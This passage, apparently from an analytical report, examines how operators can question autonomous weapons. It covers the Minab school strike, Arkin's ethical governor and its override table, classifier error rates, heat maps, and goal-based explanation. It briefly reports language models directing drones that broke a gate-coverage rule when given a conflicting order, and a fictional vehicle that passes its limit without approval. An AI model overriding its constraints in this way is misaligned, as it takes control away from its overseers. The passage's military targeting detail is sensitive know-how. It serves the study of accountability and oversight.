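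Limits also work better in some places than in others. If a stretch of desert contains only enemy tanks, it hardly matters how the weapon chooses among them. But when there is a hospital on the edge of the search area, a boundary and a one-hour window don't settle what will happen near it. Wood could rightly answer that a responsible deployer would shrink the area or keep the drone on the ground, but the deployer first has to know there is a problem. The precautions in his anti-tank example are possible only because someone discovered that the weapon confuses bulldozers with tanks. With a learned policy, the equivalent weakness may not have been discovered, and the only safe limit would then be one that keeps the weapon away from everything except lawful targets.

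Wood accepts that control requires competence and that deployers must be able to foresee the weapon's effects reasonably well. He also assumes that armies act in good faith, and he excludes weapons that keep learning in the field. His objections to the third premise succeed for weapons with a simple target profile, and for any weapon used where people can rule out every wrong target. They fail for a weapon that operates near civilians and either plans its own attack or has learned how to attack.

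### Minab and the case for measurement

The reply to Maoz agrees that people understand military AI too poorly, but proposes a different remedy. It argues that words such as "intention" and "goal" suggest a mind where there is only a statistical system, so people should treat any explanation of the system's reasons as a hypothesis. It supports research into how networks work inside, as long as nobody mistakes the findings for a description of a mind. Its main recommendation is that engineers measure how often each component errs, in realistic conditions and against people trying to fool it, and publish the results. A commander could then be held accountable for using a system with known error rates.

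Its main example is the American strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. According to the reply, the model that helped select the school was using old data and had no hidden aim, and a component that checked the age of the data would probably have caught the mistake.

News reports largely confirm what the reply says about the data. The Washington Post (2026) and Reuters (2026) reported on 11 March, citing unnamed sources, that the strike may have resulted from bad or outdated targeting information. The fullest account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which relies on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. Two Tomahawks killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role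 in the War on Iran*, puts the death toll at over 170.

The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 it had its own entrances and walls separating it from the base, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and brightly painted walls. The Los Angeles Times reports that an American analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The database went on listing the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, citing the New York Times, adds that targeters used satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. That is hard to reconcile with the 2018 commercial image, unless the military's images were somewhat older or much less clear.

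AI's contribution is far less certain than the reply suggests. Staff entered the site, with its outdated label, into the Maven Smart System, a program made by the company Palantir that combines more than 150 kinds of data and helps plan strikes. According to the Los Angeles Times, the site was among the recommended targets for the first day. Klare reports that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets across the campaign. Palantir said that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault in the Minab strike.

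Earlier reports mostly blame people for the strike. Semafor's sources take this view in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Futurism, citing the New York Times, reported that officers had created the target coordinates from outdated data, and that investigators were still examining whether any AI model was to blame. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*, also citing the New York Times, notes that the attack did not necessarily involve the Maven tools that run on Anthropic's model Claude.

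None of these reports establishes whether a model proposed the school, ranked it or only displayed it. They also do not support the reply's suggestion that the model's weak spatial and temporal reasoning played a part. The Pentagon's findings might settle the matter, but The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October 2026 that officials planned to withhold them until after the elections at the earliest. The United States had not publicly accepted responsibility by late September.

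Suppose an officer had been able to question the targeting system about the site. The system would have answered that the target was a Revolutionary Guard facility and that the strike would help paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. If the officer had asked whether it would ever recommend a school, it might have said no. All of these answers would have matched what the system contained, and the missiles would still have hit the school. The officer needed to ask when anyone had last confirmed that the site was military, and from which image. If the record included dates, the answer would have shown that the information was years old.

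The fourth premise is therefore false if "questioning" covers only goals and rules. An operator also has to be able to ask about data, and a system can often check data without being asked. Staff used to spend hours preparing target lists. Before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of this work to several minutes, officials told the Los Angeles Times, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. People working at that pace are unlikely to ask about the date of every entry. Some staff at Central Command, which conducted the strike, expected Maven to flag stale information by itself. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the work.

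An ordinary human check might also have caught the mistake. According to the Los Angeles Times, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's units for preventing civilian harm. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, and nobody from any such team reviewed the site, though it is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts. People approved the target at Minab, so it was not an attack by an autonomous weapon. But an autonomous weapon with an outdated map of protected sites could make the same mistake, with nobody reviewing its choice of target before it struck.

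Error rates also have gaps, because a commander decides about one attack and an error rate is an average over many. Imagine a weapon that wrongly attacks in 10% of scenes near building sites and 0.1% of scenes elsewhere. If one test scene in eleven is near a building site, its overall error rate is 1%. A commander about to send it to a building site would learn almost nothing from that figure. The reply does call for measuring the conditions in which performance gets worse, which would reveal the problem if the testers had thought of building sites. An operator who can ask the weapon about the bulldozers at today's target doesn't have to rely on the testers having thought of them.

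Even a perfect test record leaves some doubt. Suppose a drone avoids hitting a hospital in all 500 of its test flights. If its true chance of hitting the hospital on any one flight were 0.6%, it would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 500 tests (0.994⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The tests therefore can't rule out a failure rate of up to about 0.6% with 95% confidence, and even that figure applies only if the real mission resembles the tests.

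Operators still need measurement, because they have good reason to rely on a weapon's answers only if someone has checked how often such answers are true. The reply is correct that measured performance has to come first, but mistaken that it can fully replace asking the weapon about the case at hand.

### Commanders, soldiers and dogs

Commanders already send out soldiers whose reasoning they can't inspect. A commander can ask a soldier what he plans to do, what he would do if a bus appeared, and afterwards why he fired. The soldier may lie or forget, or sincerely give a reason that had little to do with what he did. If armies accept this from soldiers, it may seem inconsistent to require faithful answers from weapons.

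In his paper on explainable AI, Wood goes further and compares opaque weapons to assault dogs, which can't answer questions. A handler learns to predict a dog's behaviour by training with it for a long time. Wood can tell apart six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, Buddy, including sniffing because there might be food and sniffing because there definitely is. A stranger with a written description of all six would still struggle to tell them apart, because they don't know how Buddy normally sniffs. Wood concludes that soldiers should train closely with the particular weapon they will use, which will help them more than explanations.

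The dog is good evidence that familiarity can partly make up for not being able to ask questions. But a handler often works close to the dog and may have known it for years, while a crew that launches cheap drones in batches has little time with any one of them. Still, copies of the same software behave alike, so experience with one drone could carry over to hundreds of others until an update changes how they all behave.

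Soldiers, unlike weapons, can also bear responsibility for what they do. A soldier who says he will hold his fire if a bus appears is making a promise that he can choose to keep, whereas a weapon's answer is only a prediction. If the soldier breaks the law, a court can punish him, so responsibility for the attack doesn't rest entirely on what his commander could foresee. With a weapon, a court can punish only the people who built, approved or sent it, so they need to foresee more about what it will do than a commander needs to foresee about a soldier.

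A weapon's answers are also easier to check than a soldier's. Engineers can run the same software through the same scene a thousand times, then again with a bus removed, which no one can do with a soldier. Both can give useful answers without being perfect, but armies have less excuse for leaving a weapon's answers unchecked.

### Which weapons must be open to questioning

The argument doesn't show that people must be able to question an autonomous weapon to control it. Someone who launches a radar-homing missile over open sea can predict what it will attack by reading its manual and choosing where to use it. Users of a missile defence system that fires only at fast objects on a certain course can do the same, as long as they keep airliners out of the area.

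The argument is convincing for weapons that select targets or means by planning or through training, when civilians may be within reach and nobody can set limits tight enough to protect them. Before such an attack, whoever authorises it must be able to find out what the weapon would do in the situations likely to arise, and how old and how reliable its data is. The answers could come from the weapon, a copy of its software or people who have tested it in similar conditions. The argument doesn't require the weapon to answer in flight. If nobody can get the answers before launch, the commander should narrow the area, the hours or the target profile until the answers no longer matter, or not launch the weapon.

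## Rules and constraints a weapon can state

An operator who wants to know what a weapon might attack will probably first ask which rules it follows. Some weapons could list their rules exactly. But "rule" has several meanings, not all of which cover things software can display, and even a correct list can leave the operator badly mistaken about what the weapon will hit.

### Three things people call a rule

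If a crew says its radar-hunting drone has a rule against attacking near hospitals, they might mean that programmers wrote a condition into the software, such as "if the target is within 300 metres of a protected site, do not attack." This coded rule applies on every mission, and anyone with access to the right screen can read it.

They might instead mean that the operator drew a circle around one hospital on the map before today's flight. The drone stores this mission limit as a position and a distance, so the software can display it too. But the limit lasts for one flight, and another crew's drone of the same model may not have it.

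Or they might mean only that the drone learned in training to stay away from hospitals, though no line of code requires this. If it then attacks near a hospital, the software won't register a violation, because it contains no rule that the attack would break.

Whether an operator can read or change a rule therefore depends on where it is stored. The operator can read a rule stored in a file or a map layer, and perhaps change it. If the drone learned the rule in training, nobody can read it out, and only engineers can change it, by training the drone again.

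### How the ethical governor checks an attack

Reading a weapon's rules is of little use to an operator unless those rules control whether it fires. A language-model agent might have "stay away from hospitals" in its instructions and still order an attack on one. The roboticist Ronald Arkin tried to prevent such violations by putting the rules in a separate component that checks every proposed attack. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009) built a prototype, described in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, and ran it on a simulated unmanned aircraft. They named it after the governor that keeps a steam engine within safe limits.

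The governor stores each rule as a record, which gives the rule's type (prohibition or obligation), its origin, whether it is active, a short and a full description in English, and a logical formula. Prohibitions from the laws of war stay in a long-term store. A short-term store holds the mission's rules of engagement, which are a military's orders about when its forces may or must use force. When the aircraft's control software proposes an attack, the governor does the following:

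1. It converts sensor readings, map data and mission settings into simple statements, such as "target identified" or "target near a cultural landmark".
2. It retrieves all the active rules.
3. It checks the prohibitions, and blocks the attack if any of their formulas is true.
4. It checks the obligations, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged", and blocks the attack unless at least one is true.
5. It searches for a weapon and a release point that would destroy the target without breaking a prohibition or causing more collateral damage than the target's importance allows. If it finds none, it blocks the attack.

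If F₁ to Fₘ are the prohibitions and O₁ to Oₙ the obligations, an attack passes steps 3 and 4 only if

¬(F₁ ∨ … ∨ Fₘ) ∧ (O₁ ∨ … ∨ Oₙ)

is true, meaning that no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does. The aircraft holds fire by default.

In one simulation, enemy fighters had gathered for a funeral in a cemetery inside the zone where the aircraft could attack. The control software proposed an attack. The governor found that the target was near a cultural landmark, blocked the attack, and reported which prohibition it had applied. An operator who asked why the aircraft held fire could get a faithful answer, because the governor reported the same formula it had used to block the attack.

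The English descriptions are less dependable, because the governor doesn't use them in its reasoning. In Arkin and colleagues' example, the full description prohibits attacks on cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art or science. The formula blocks attacks on any identified target *near* such property. An operator who had read only the full description might expect the aircraft to attack fighters standing beside a church, but it would not. This mismatch makes the aircraft more cautious than the description suggests, but a programmer could easily create one that makes it less cautious, so somebody has to test whether the text on the screen matches the formula.

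A missing fact could also cause the governor to fail. If the cemetery isn't on the map, the statement about a landmark may never appear, so no prohibition would apply. The governor would permit the attack and correctly report that it broke no rule. A similar gap in the data put the school in Minab on an American target list.

### Showing the reason and recording an override

*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a companion program, the responsibility advisor, that shows the operator the governor's rules. Before a mission, the operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of their last training, and selects a mission that a commander has already approved. The program then displays each obligation to use force in plain text, and the operator must accept them one by one. Next, it displays any prohibitions that have changed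 since the operator's training. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility.

This largely answers the question "What would you refuse?", but the operator has to remember the prohibitions that haven't changed. An operator trained eight months ago might see two new prohibitions and only vaguely remember the older ones.

The design also lets people override the governor's decisions during a mission, but permitting an attack it has blocked takes much more effort than stopping one it has permitted.

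| Governor's decision | Operator's action | Result | What the override requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | None | The weapon cannot fire | |
| Do not fire | Override | The weapon can fire | Codes from two people, and acceptance of each violated constraint |
| Fire | None | The weapon can fire | |
| Fire | Override | The weapon cannot fire | One operator, with immediate effect |

To permit a blocked attack, the operator has to tick off every constraint that the attack would violate. For each one, the screen explains why the software considers it violated and, on request, restates the relevant law. Ideally, a superior supplies the second code. The system then logs the override and notifies higher authorities. Arkin and colleagues hope that this notice will make operators think twice. They also suggest that it may be wise to leave out this kind of override, so that the system can err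 only by not firing.

Arkin and colleagues had built only part of the advisor, and the evidence for it is thin. In their feasibility test, an experimenter posing as a new user found that the right obligations and prohibitions appeared in two scenarios. This doesn't show that a real operator would understand them or make better decisions. The design works only if the rules are explicit, so they kept opaque machine learning out of the components that apply the rules. One component may change the constraints after a mission, but the operator must see the changes before the next one.

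### Putting orders into machine-readable form

The governor's rules were ready for a computer to apply, but commanders give their orders in ordinary language. In armies that practise "mission command", a commander states the intent, meaning the purpose of the operation, the general method and the desired end state, and subordinates work out the rest. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) want to extend this practice to machines. They argue that demands for human *control* assume constant supervision, which is slow and depends on radio links that an enemy can jam.

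A machine can follow an intent only if somebody encodes it. Hepworth and colleagues say the encoding must cover the basic actions, the larger activities they make up, the constraints and the intent itself. They suggest building it on Onto4MAT, a structured vocabulary for teams of people and machines. They consider JSwarm a first step; it is a compact language for directing swarms that takes its structure from Jingulu, an Australian Aboriginal language. They don't write out an encoding for their own example, but other research suggests what the work would involve.

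Someone first has to pick out the goals and constraints in an order such as "Destroy the radar before the helicopters arrive at noon, and keep away from the hospital." *A Computational Interface to Translate Strategic Intent from Unstructured Language* (2022) trains a program to do this, but calls the task "non-trivial". It also mentions that people could instead enter their intent through a structured interface. *Towards an Intention Abstraction Layer for Autonomous Industrial Systems* (2026), which concerns industrial machinery, combines the two by having a language model translate ordinary sentences into a fixed list of terms. With any of these methods, an encoding that keeps only goals and constraints can lose the order's purpose. If the helicopter flight is cancelled, a human subordinate would ask whether to go ahead, while a drone that stores only "radar destroyed by noon" would still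 attack.

Next, each term needs a link to something in the drone's software. *Pluggable Social Artificial Intelligence for Enabling Human-Agent Teaming* (2019) calls these links "semantic anchors". "The hospital" could refer to a stored position, which the software compares with the target's position. But if the drone is supposed to recognise hospitals with a neural network, there may be no single variable to link to the word.

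Someone also has to supply numbers that the order left out. The commander said "keep away", and a programmer or staff officer made it 300 metres. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of research on automated driving, notes that legal experts need to check whether such added thresholds are defensible. It also says that encoding an entire traffic code is arduous and that researchers often begin with a small part, such as the rules for motorways. For weapons, Arkin and colleagues assign responsibility for the result to both the people who write the rules of engagement and those who translate them. An operator who asks about the 300 metres should therefore be able to learn who chose the figure.

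Finally, the encoding has to specify what happens when the machine can't keep within a limit. Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the problem, perhaps unintentionally, with a fictional unmanned vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to put concealment before speed, and to notify him with a recommendation if a detour adds more than 5% to the journey time. The vehicle repeats the plan and its main constraints back to him. A fallen tree later forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle tries to notify the commander but has no signal, so it takes the detour anyway. He approves once the message gets through.

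The story presents this as good initiative, and for an ambulance it probably is. But the commander could not have learned from the vehicle's summary of its orders what it would do if it passed the limit without a link. His order also left this unclear, because it required a notification but didn't specify whether the vehicle had to wait for a reply. If the limit had been the edge of an attack zone, that ambiguity could have led to deaths. The American directive of 2012 on autonomous weapons took the opposite approach. It required a weapon to seek further input or stop if it couldn't complete an engagement as its operator intended, according to *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020). An operator therefore needs to know, for every limit, whether the software may relax it and under what conditions.

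Firlej and Taeihagh also note that rules of engagement may be secret. Armies therefore have a reason to restrict who can read a weapon's rules, because an enemy who recovered an unencrypted drone could learn from them, for example, which places it never attacks.

### When the rule is right and the target is wrong

A weapon can display its rule correctly, apply it every time, and still attack the wrong objects. Suppose a force gives several drones the rule "attack only air-defence radars" and sends them into an area with 4 such radars and 36 civilian vehicles. An image classifier correctly labels 95% of the radars as radars, but also mislabels 2% of civilian vehicles as radars. The drones inspect every object once and attack whatever the classifier labels a radar.

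On average they will attack 4 × 0.95 = 3.8 radars and 36 × 0.02 = 0.72 civilian vehicles. The share of attacks that hit the wrong object is then

0.72 / (3.8 + 0.72) ≈ 0.16,

or about one in six. If the classifier's mistakes are independent of one another, the chance that the drones attack at least one civilian vehicle is 1 − 0.98³⁶, or about 52%.

An operator who asked for the rule would be told "attack only air-defence radars". This would match the code, except that the code treats anything the classifier accepts as a radar. The governor has the same weakness because its formulas depend on the statement "target identified". Arkin and colleagues say that a major assumption of their research is that machines can eventually distinguish targets accurately in war.

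The share of wrong attacks also depends on how many civilian vehicles are in the area. If it's market day and there are 360, the drones will attack 7.2 of them on average, and about 65% of their attacks will be wrong, even though the rule and the classifier haven't changed. The operator could ask the engineers for a stricter setting that accepts, say, 80% of radars and 0.2% of civilian vehicles. With 36 civilian vehicles, only about 2% of attacks would then be wrong, but the drones would miss 0.8 radars on average instead of 0.2. To choose sensibly between the settings, the operator needs the error rates and a rough count of the traffic, and the rule includes neither.

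Some campaigners think error rates are not enough. In *Predictability & understanding technology*, a podcast for Article 36, Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi (2021) argue that users must be able to explain which external conditions will make a weapon apply force. If engineers have trained software to recognise tanks but don't know which features it responds to, a user can say only that the weapon will attack things that look like tanks. Minor and colleagues suggest that such software might be an unacceptable basis for a target profile.

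This may be too strict for a weapon used in conditions that closely match its tests, since a crew with good error rates can foresee a lot without knowing which features the classifier uses. But the 2% is an average over test images. Suppose the classifier responds to dishes on roofs, and most of the 36 vehicles are television vans. The drones might then attack many more than the expected 0.72 vehicles, and only someone who knew about the dishes could have predicted that.

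### What a heat map tells an operator

Engineers often look for such features with heat maps. One method, RISE, covers random patches of the image thousands of times and records the classifier's score each time. It then marks the areas that tended to be visible when the score was high. It doesn't need access to the classifier's internals.

*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (Anneken, Burkart and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the German sensor maker HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, gives a hypothetical example of how a heat map might help. An officer on a submarine sees an unknown vessel through the periscope. The classifier gives 28% to "training ship", which the paper treats as a more or less civilian class, and 20% to "patrol boat", a military one. Because the scores are close, the system prompts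 the officer to look. The heat map for the military label highlights something at the bow. The officer zooms in, recognises a whaling harpoon and concludes that the vessel is a fishing boat.

The officer and the mission are invented, but the scores and heat maps come from a real photograph of a whaling ship, which Anneken and colleagues chose for the purpose. One selected picture shows that a heat map can expose a mistake, but not how often it does. The officer also needed to know what a harpoon was and that whalers carry them, because the map showed only where to look.

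If the operator of a radar-hunting drone asks why it mistook a van for a radar, a heat map could show that the dish on the roof mattered more than the road behind it. This is useful because a classifier that responds to the background is likely to fail elsewhere. But the map doesn't show whether the dish's shape, colour or shadow mattered, or whether the drone would have made the same mistake without the dish. An engineer would have to edit the picture and run the classifier again to find out. The map also doesn't show whether the label is right, since a map for a real radar would highlight the dish too and look just as sensible. The nearly identical maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" are an extreme case of this problem.

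Heat maps are also poorly suited to autonomous weapons. The submarine's system alerted the officer because its result was inconclusive, whereas the classifier in the radar example accepted the 0.72 civilian vehicles, possibly with high scores and no warning. Before launch, there is no image of that day's target to explain, and after launch the operator may have no link to the weapon. Heat maps are therefore probably more useful to engineers, who can study hundreds of them before deployment and add a warning about roof dishes to the manual.

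### Proportionality and other terms that resist encoding

Some rules are hard to encode even with perfect sensors. The proportionality rule in the law of war prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Applying it requires someone to compare two things that have no common unit.

The ethical governor makes the comparison with a grid that rates a target's importance from 1 to 5 and the expected collateral damage as none, low, medium or high. A target at level 1 justifies no collateral damage, level 2 allows low damage, levels 3 and 4 allow medium, and level 5 allows high. The governor could easily show an operator which cell of the grid permitted an attack, but the operator would also need to know who rated the target and what counts as "low". Arkin and colleagues say the grid's values are purely hypothetical.

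Their second simulation shows how much depends on the rating. An enemy convoy is near a hospital, a full apartment building and a taxi. The governor finds a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi. Targets in the area are rated 2, and the grid would have forbidden this attack at level 1. The report calls a rating of 2 relatively low, but describes the targets' importance as moderate when it explains the convoy attack. A commander could rate targets just as inconsistently, and a rating could go out of date during a flight if the convoy turned back. At level 5, the grid permits high damage with no upper limit, apart from separate prohibitions such as the one protecting hospitals, but the law requires the comparison for every target.

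Anneken and colleagues say that officers must weigh a threat against the risks of responding in each situation, and that this usually requires human control. In another of their scenarios, software that guards a camp detects people approaching but can't tell whether they are running or playing. Cameras then show that they are children, and a simple rule engine recommends that local police escort them away. Even if the engine's rules were perfectly readable, its advice would be useless or dangerous without a correct description of the scene.

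Surrender poses the same difficulty. The governor's algorithm has a branch that directs friendly forces to take surrendered or wounded targets prisoner. The branch takes a couple of lines of code, but an aircraft would also have to recognise a surrender from the air.

### Rules that conflict

Two clear rules can still require incompatible actions. The governor settles the most serious conflicts with a fixed order, in which any prohibition overrides every obligation. In the cemetery, the protection of cultural property overrode an obligation to attack enemy fighters. An operator can learn this order once and rely on it. The order doesn't help when two limits of the same rank conflict, for instance if the drone must return within an hour without flying over the hospital, but a headwind makes every other route too slow.

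Language models settle conflicts less predictably. In *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026), four small models directed simulated drones and ground robots at a checkpoint with four gates. One rule required at least one machine at every gate. When the order was "Send all assets to the east gate immediately", some models followed it and left other gates uncovered. A strict scoring method counted this as a failure, but a more lenient one, in which the same model judged the outcome under different instructions, could count it as a success.

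The best model, Google's Gemma-2B, handled all ten test commands correctly. That is weak evidence of reliability, because a system that fails on a quarter of commands would get all ten right in about 6% of such tests (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.06).

The design also makes it harder to learn which rules mattered. Anyone could read the file of rules, but for each order the software gives the model only the three rules whose wording is most similar to the order's. "Destroy the radar on the northern edge" shares few words with a rule about hospitals, so that rule might not be among the three. An operator who had read the whole file would expect the model to consider the hospital rule. To answer truthfully which rules affected a decision, the software would have to log the three it selected.

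It is better to find conflicts before launch. *Towards an Intention Abstraction Layer for Autonomous Industrial Systems* describes an industrial design in which software compares each new instruction with all the active ones and warns of incompatible demands on the same resources at the same time. It could warn a crew that "return within an hour" conflicts with "wait until the radar transmits, however long that takes". It probably wouldn't catch the headwind problem, because the two limits conflict only in certain weather. To find that problem, the operator would have to ask what the drone would do in a strong wind.

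*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes running rules of engagement, the commander's intent and each mission plan as legal clauses that a legal officer has reviewed. For some kinds of attack, the software would authorise force only if separate checks, each set up for a different officer, all allowed it, so it would hold fire if the checks conflicted. The paper leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper, but claims that a military system built this way would apply the commander's judgment to each engagement at machine speed. That claim is overstated, because the clauses apply the judgment the commander made when approving them. If two clauses conflict in a way that nobody foresaw, the commander has made no judgment about that conflict.

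## Answers drawn from written goals and plans

An operator can learn from a list of rules what a weapon must not do, but not what it is trying to achieve or why it chose one method over another. Some software stores its goals and plans as data, which another program can look up and use to answer questions. Engineers have built such programs for military simulators since the 1990s. Armies use these simulators to train people and test tactics, and it is hard to tell just by watching whether a computer-controlled pilot or soldier is acting as a real one would.

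### Debrief and the simulated fighter pilot

After a mission, fighter pilots usually describe what happened and explain their main decisions. *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (Johnson, 1994) describes Debrief, a program that produces similar explanations for a simulated pilot. In the paper's example, the simulated pilot patrols in a loop, detects an unknown aircraft on radar, gets confirmation from a surveillance plane that the aircraft is hostile, and shoots it down.

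The user reads a summary of the mission, selects a statement in it, and chooses a type of question. If the statement is "I started using my weapons", one reason given is that the pilot had already selected an interception path. Debrief also reports that in slightly different circumstances the pilot might have flown closer first. The user can then ask why the pilot considered the rules of engagement satisfied. The answer is that the aircraft was hostile, that electronic sensors had identified it, and that the surveillance plane had confirmed the identification.

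Debrief finds these reasons by experiment:

1. During the mission, it records each important decision and any facts that have changed since the last one.
2. When the user asks about a decision, it reconstructs the facts as they stood at that moment.
3. It runs the pilot's decision software on a copy of those facts, disconnected from the aircraft's controls, and checks that the software makes the same decision again.
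4. It removes one fact and runs the software again. If the decision changes, the fact mattered.
5. If that fact is an object with several properties, such as the enemy aircraft, it tests the properties one by one in the same way.

Explaining the decision to use weapons took seven reruns with altered facts. Two showed that the enemy aircraft mattered, and the other five showed which of its properties did. Over 6,000 rules fire in a typical mission, so a list of them would be useless to a pilot. The reruns instead identify the facts that affected the decision, without describing the system's internal workings.

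Such answers are probably faithful, because Debrief tests the same software that made the decision. But Johnson acknowledges that it may miss a decision's dependence on the absence of something, such as friendly aircraft, unless the programmers store that absence explicitly. Removing facts one at a time could also hide two reasons that are each sufficient. If a hospital and a crowd would each have been enough to make a drone hold its fire, removing either fact changes nothing, so neither seems to matter. Engineers could also remove facts in pairs, but 20 facts make 190 pairs to test.

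Fighter pilots from the US Naval Reserve tried Debrief during its development. Johnson reports that the explanations were extremely helpful for checking the simulated pilot's behaviour and building confidence in it, though he gives no figures. The pilots didn't much mind the program's clumsy English, but they often wanted to question the statements inside an explanation, so Johnson added questions about beliefs. An operator would probably want the same from a weapon, because "I attacked because the vehicle was hostile" is of little use to someone who can't ask how the software established that.

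### The soldiers of Full Spectrum Command

Full Spectrum Command is a computer game that the US Army commissioned to train infantry captains. The player plans an urban attack by about 120 simulated soldiers, directs it, and then reviews a replay. During the replay, the player can click on a soldier and ask about that soldier's platoon, as van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso (2004) explain in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior*. According to Core, Lane and colleagues (2006), in *Building Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems*, the term "explainable artificial intelligence" originated with this project.

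The game's software breaks each order into smaller tasks. It splits "clear the building" into "secure the perimeter" and "assault the building", then divides the assault by floor and room. The player chooses from a fixed menu of five questions, which the designers used so that the software could answer every one. If the player asks for the platoon's mission, the software gives the order and its immediate steps. The other four questions concern the platoon's progress, organisation, numbers and ammunition.

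None of the five is a "why" question. The programmers had written down how to carry out each task but not why it should be done that way, so the software could not explain why a platoon has to secure the perimeter before the assault. A human sergeant could presumably say that this order stops enemy fighters from escaping or getting help.

Early versions also answered questions about squads and smaller teams. Van Lent and colleagues removed these answers, partly to keep players focused on their platoons and partly because they revealed behaviour that did not match Army doctrine. The second reason is defensible in a training game but would be a very bad one for removing answers from a weapon, because operators most need to know when the weapon departs from what they have learned to expect.

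Core and colleagues, who worked on the follow-up project, give the example of an observer who wants to know whether a simulated rifleman checks its rules of engagement before firing. Without a way to question it, the observer has to watch simulations until the rifleman happens to fire when the rules forbid it. It would be quicker to ask about a single shot and see whether the check was part of its reasoning.

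Whether this works depends on how the programmers stored the behaviour. Core and colleagues describe three situations:

| How the simulator stores behaviour | How the explanation program gets its information | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Plans with goals, preconditions and effects | It imports them automatically | Few simulators store all this |
| Rules of the form "if this, do that" | People mark which parts are preconditions and effects | Programmers may not update the marks |
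| Fixed procedures | Experts write a separate description by hand | Every change in behaviour has to be copied into the description |

The weakness of fixed procedures is the most serious for a weapon. If a software update makes a drone attack from a greater distance and nobody updates the separate description, the drone's explanations will not match its behaviour. When Core and colleagues instead imported the behaviour directly, for a simulated doctor in another training program, they also found errors in the simulator's own model of the doctor's actions.

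### Beliefs, desires and intentions

Many later programs of this kind explain the behavior of belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. Beliefs are stored statements about the world, desires are goals, and intentions are the plans the software has adopted. The terms come from philosophical work on human action, but here they are only names for kinds of data.

A BDI agent chooses its plans from a library that programmers have written. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012) writes each entry in the library as

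φ[α]ψ,

which means that α is a reasonable plan for achieving ψ when the agent believes φ. For a radar-hunting drone, φ could be "the valley is free of fog", α could be "enter the valley, then climb", and ψ could be "in position to attack". As *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) explains, certain events trigger a search of the library for a matching plan. One such event could be a new goal. The plan may contain further goals, which the agent pursues in the same way.

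This structure suits explanation because people also explain actions by what someone believed and wanted. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020), a review of the field, gives the example of a boy who opened a window, which could be explained by his belief that someone was outside or by his desire to see who it was. The review describes an early method that logged an agent's beliefs, goals and actions and, on request, selected some of them as the explanation. The hard part is choosing which ones, because most of the log is irrelevant to the question.

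### Walking up the goal tree

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, presents an algorithm for making that choice. It treats the agent's plans as a tree, with the main goal at the top and single actions at the bottom. Some goals require all the steps below them, while others require only one of several options. Part of the drone's tree might look like this:

- **Destroy the radar** (do all, in order)
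  - Locate the radar
  - Get into position (choose one)
    - Use the valley, if it is free of fog: enter the valley, then climb
    - Use the ridge, if the radar is off: cross the ridge, then descend
  - Attack the radar

Suppose the valley was clear, the radar was on, and the drone entered the valley. If the operator asks why, the algorithm starts at "enter the valley" and collects three kinds of reason.

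The algorithm finds the goals by walking up the tree. The drone entered the valley to use the valley route, and used that route to destroy the radar. The algorithm leaves out "get into position" because the operator learns less from a goal that is only a choice between options than from the option the drone chose.

The algorithm then collects the beliefs that made the action possible and those that ruled out other options. The valley was free of fog, so the drone could use it, and the radar was on, so the drone could not use the ridge. The algorithm also includes the preconditions of this action and earlier ones, except those that an earlier step brought about.

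The third kind of reason is a preference. If the radar had been off, both routes would have been available, and the answer would have included the drone's preference for the valley.

An operator who asks "Why not the ridge?" needs less information. Both routes serve the goal of destroying the radar, so the algorithm omits that goal. It also omits the preconditions of earlier actions, on the assumption that the operator is asking about the first action that surprised them. It then checks the point where the two routes separate and reports that the condition for the ridge had failed because the radar was on. If no condition had failed, it would have reported the preference instead.

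Winikoff's example is an agent that fetches its staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including that a colleague who keeps better coffee was not in her office. If the user asks why the agent took its own card instead of a colleague's, the answer includes only two of those parts: the agent's own card was available, and the agent preferred to use it.

Sometimes the user asks only "why?" but has an alternative in mind. The algorithm then considers every alternative in the tree that could have replaced the action and drops a reason only if it is irrelevant to all of them. This is safer than guessing which alternative the user meant, but it makes the answer longer.

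Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees, each with at least 20 nodes, to measure how much shorter contrastive answers are than full explanations. Once full explanations exceeded about ten parts, they kept growing with the tree, while the typical contrastive answer stayed roughly the same length. An operator who asks about a particular alternative can therefore get a short answer even when the plan is large.

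### Testing the answers on people

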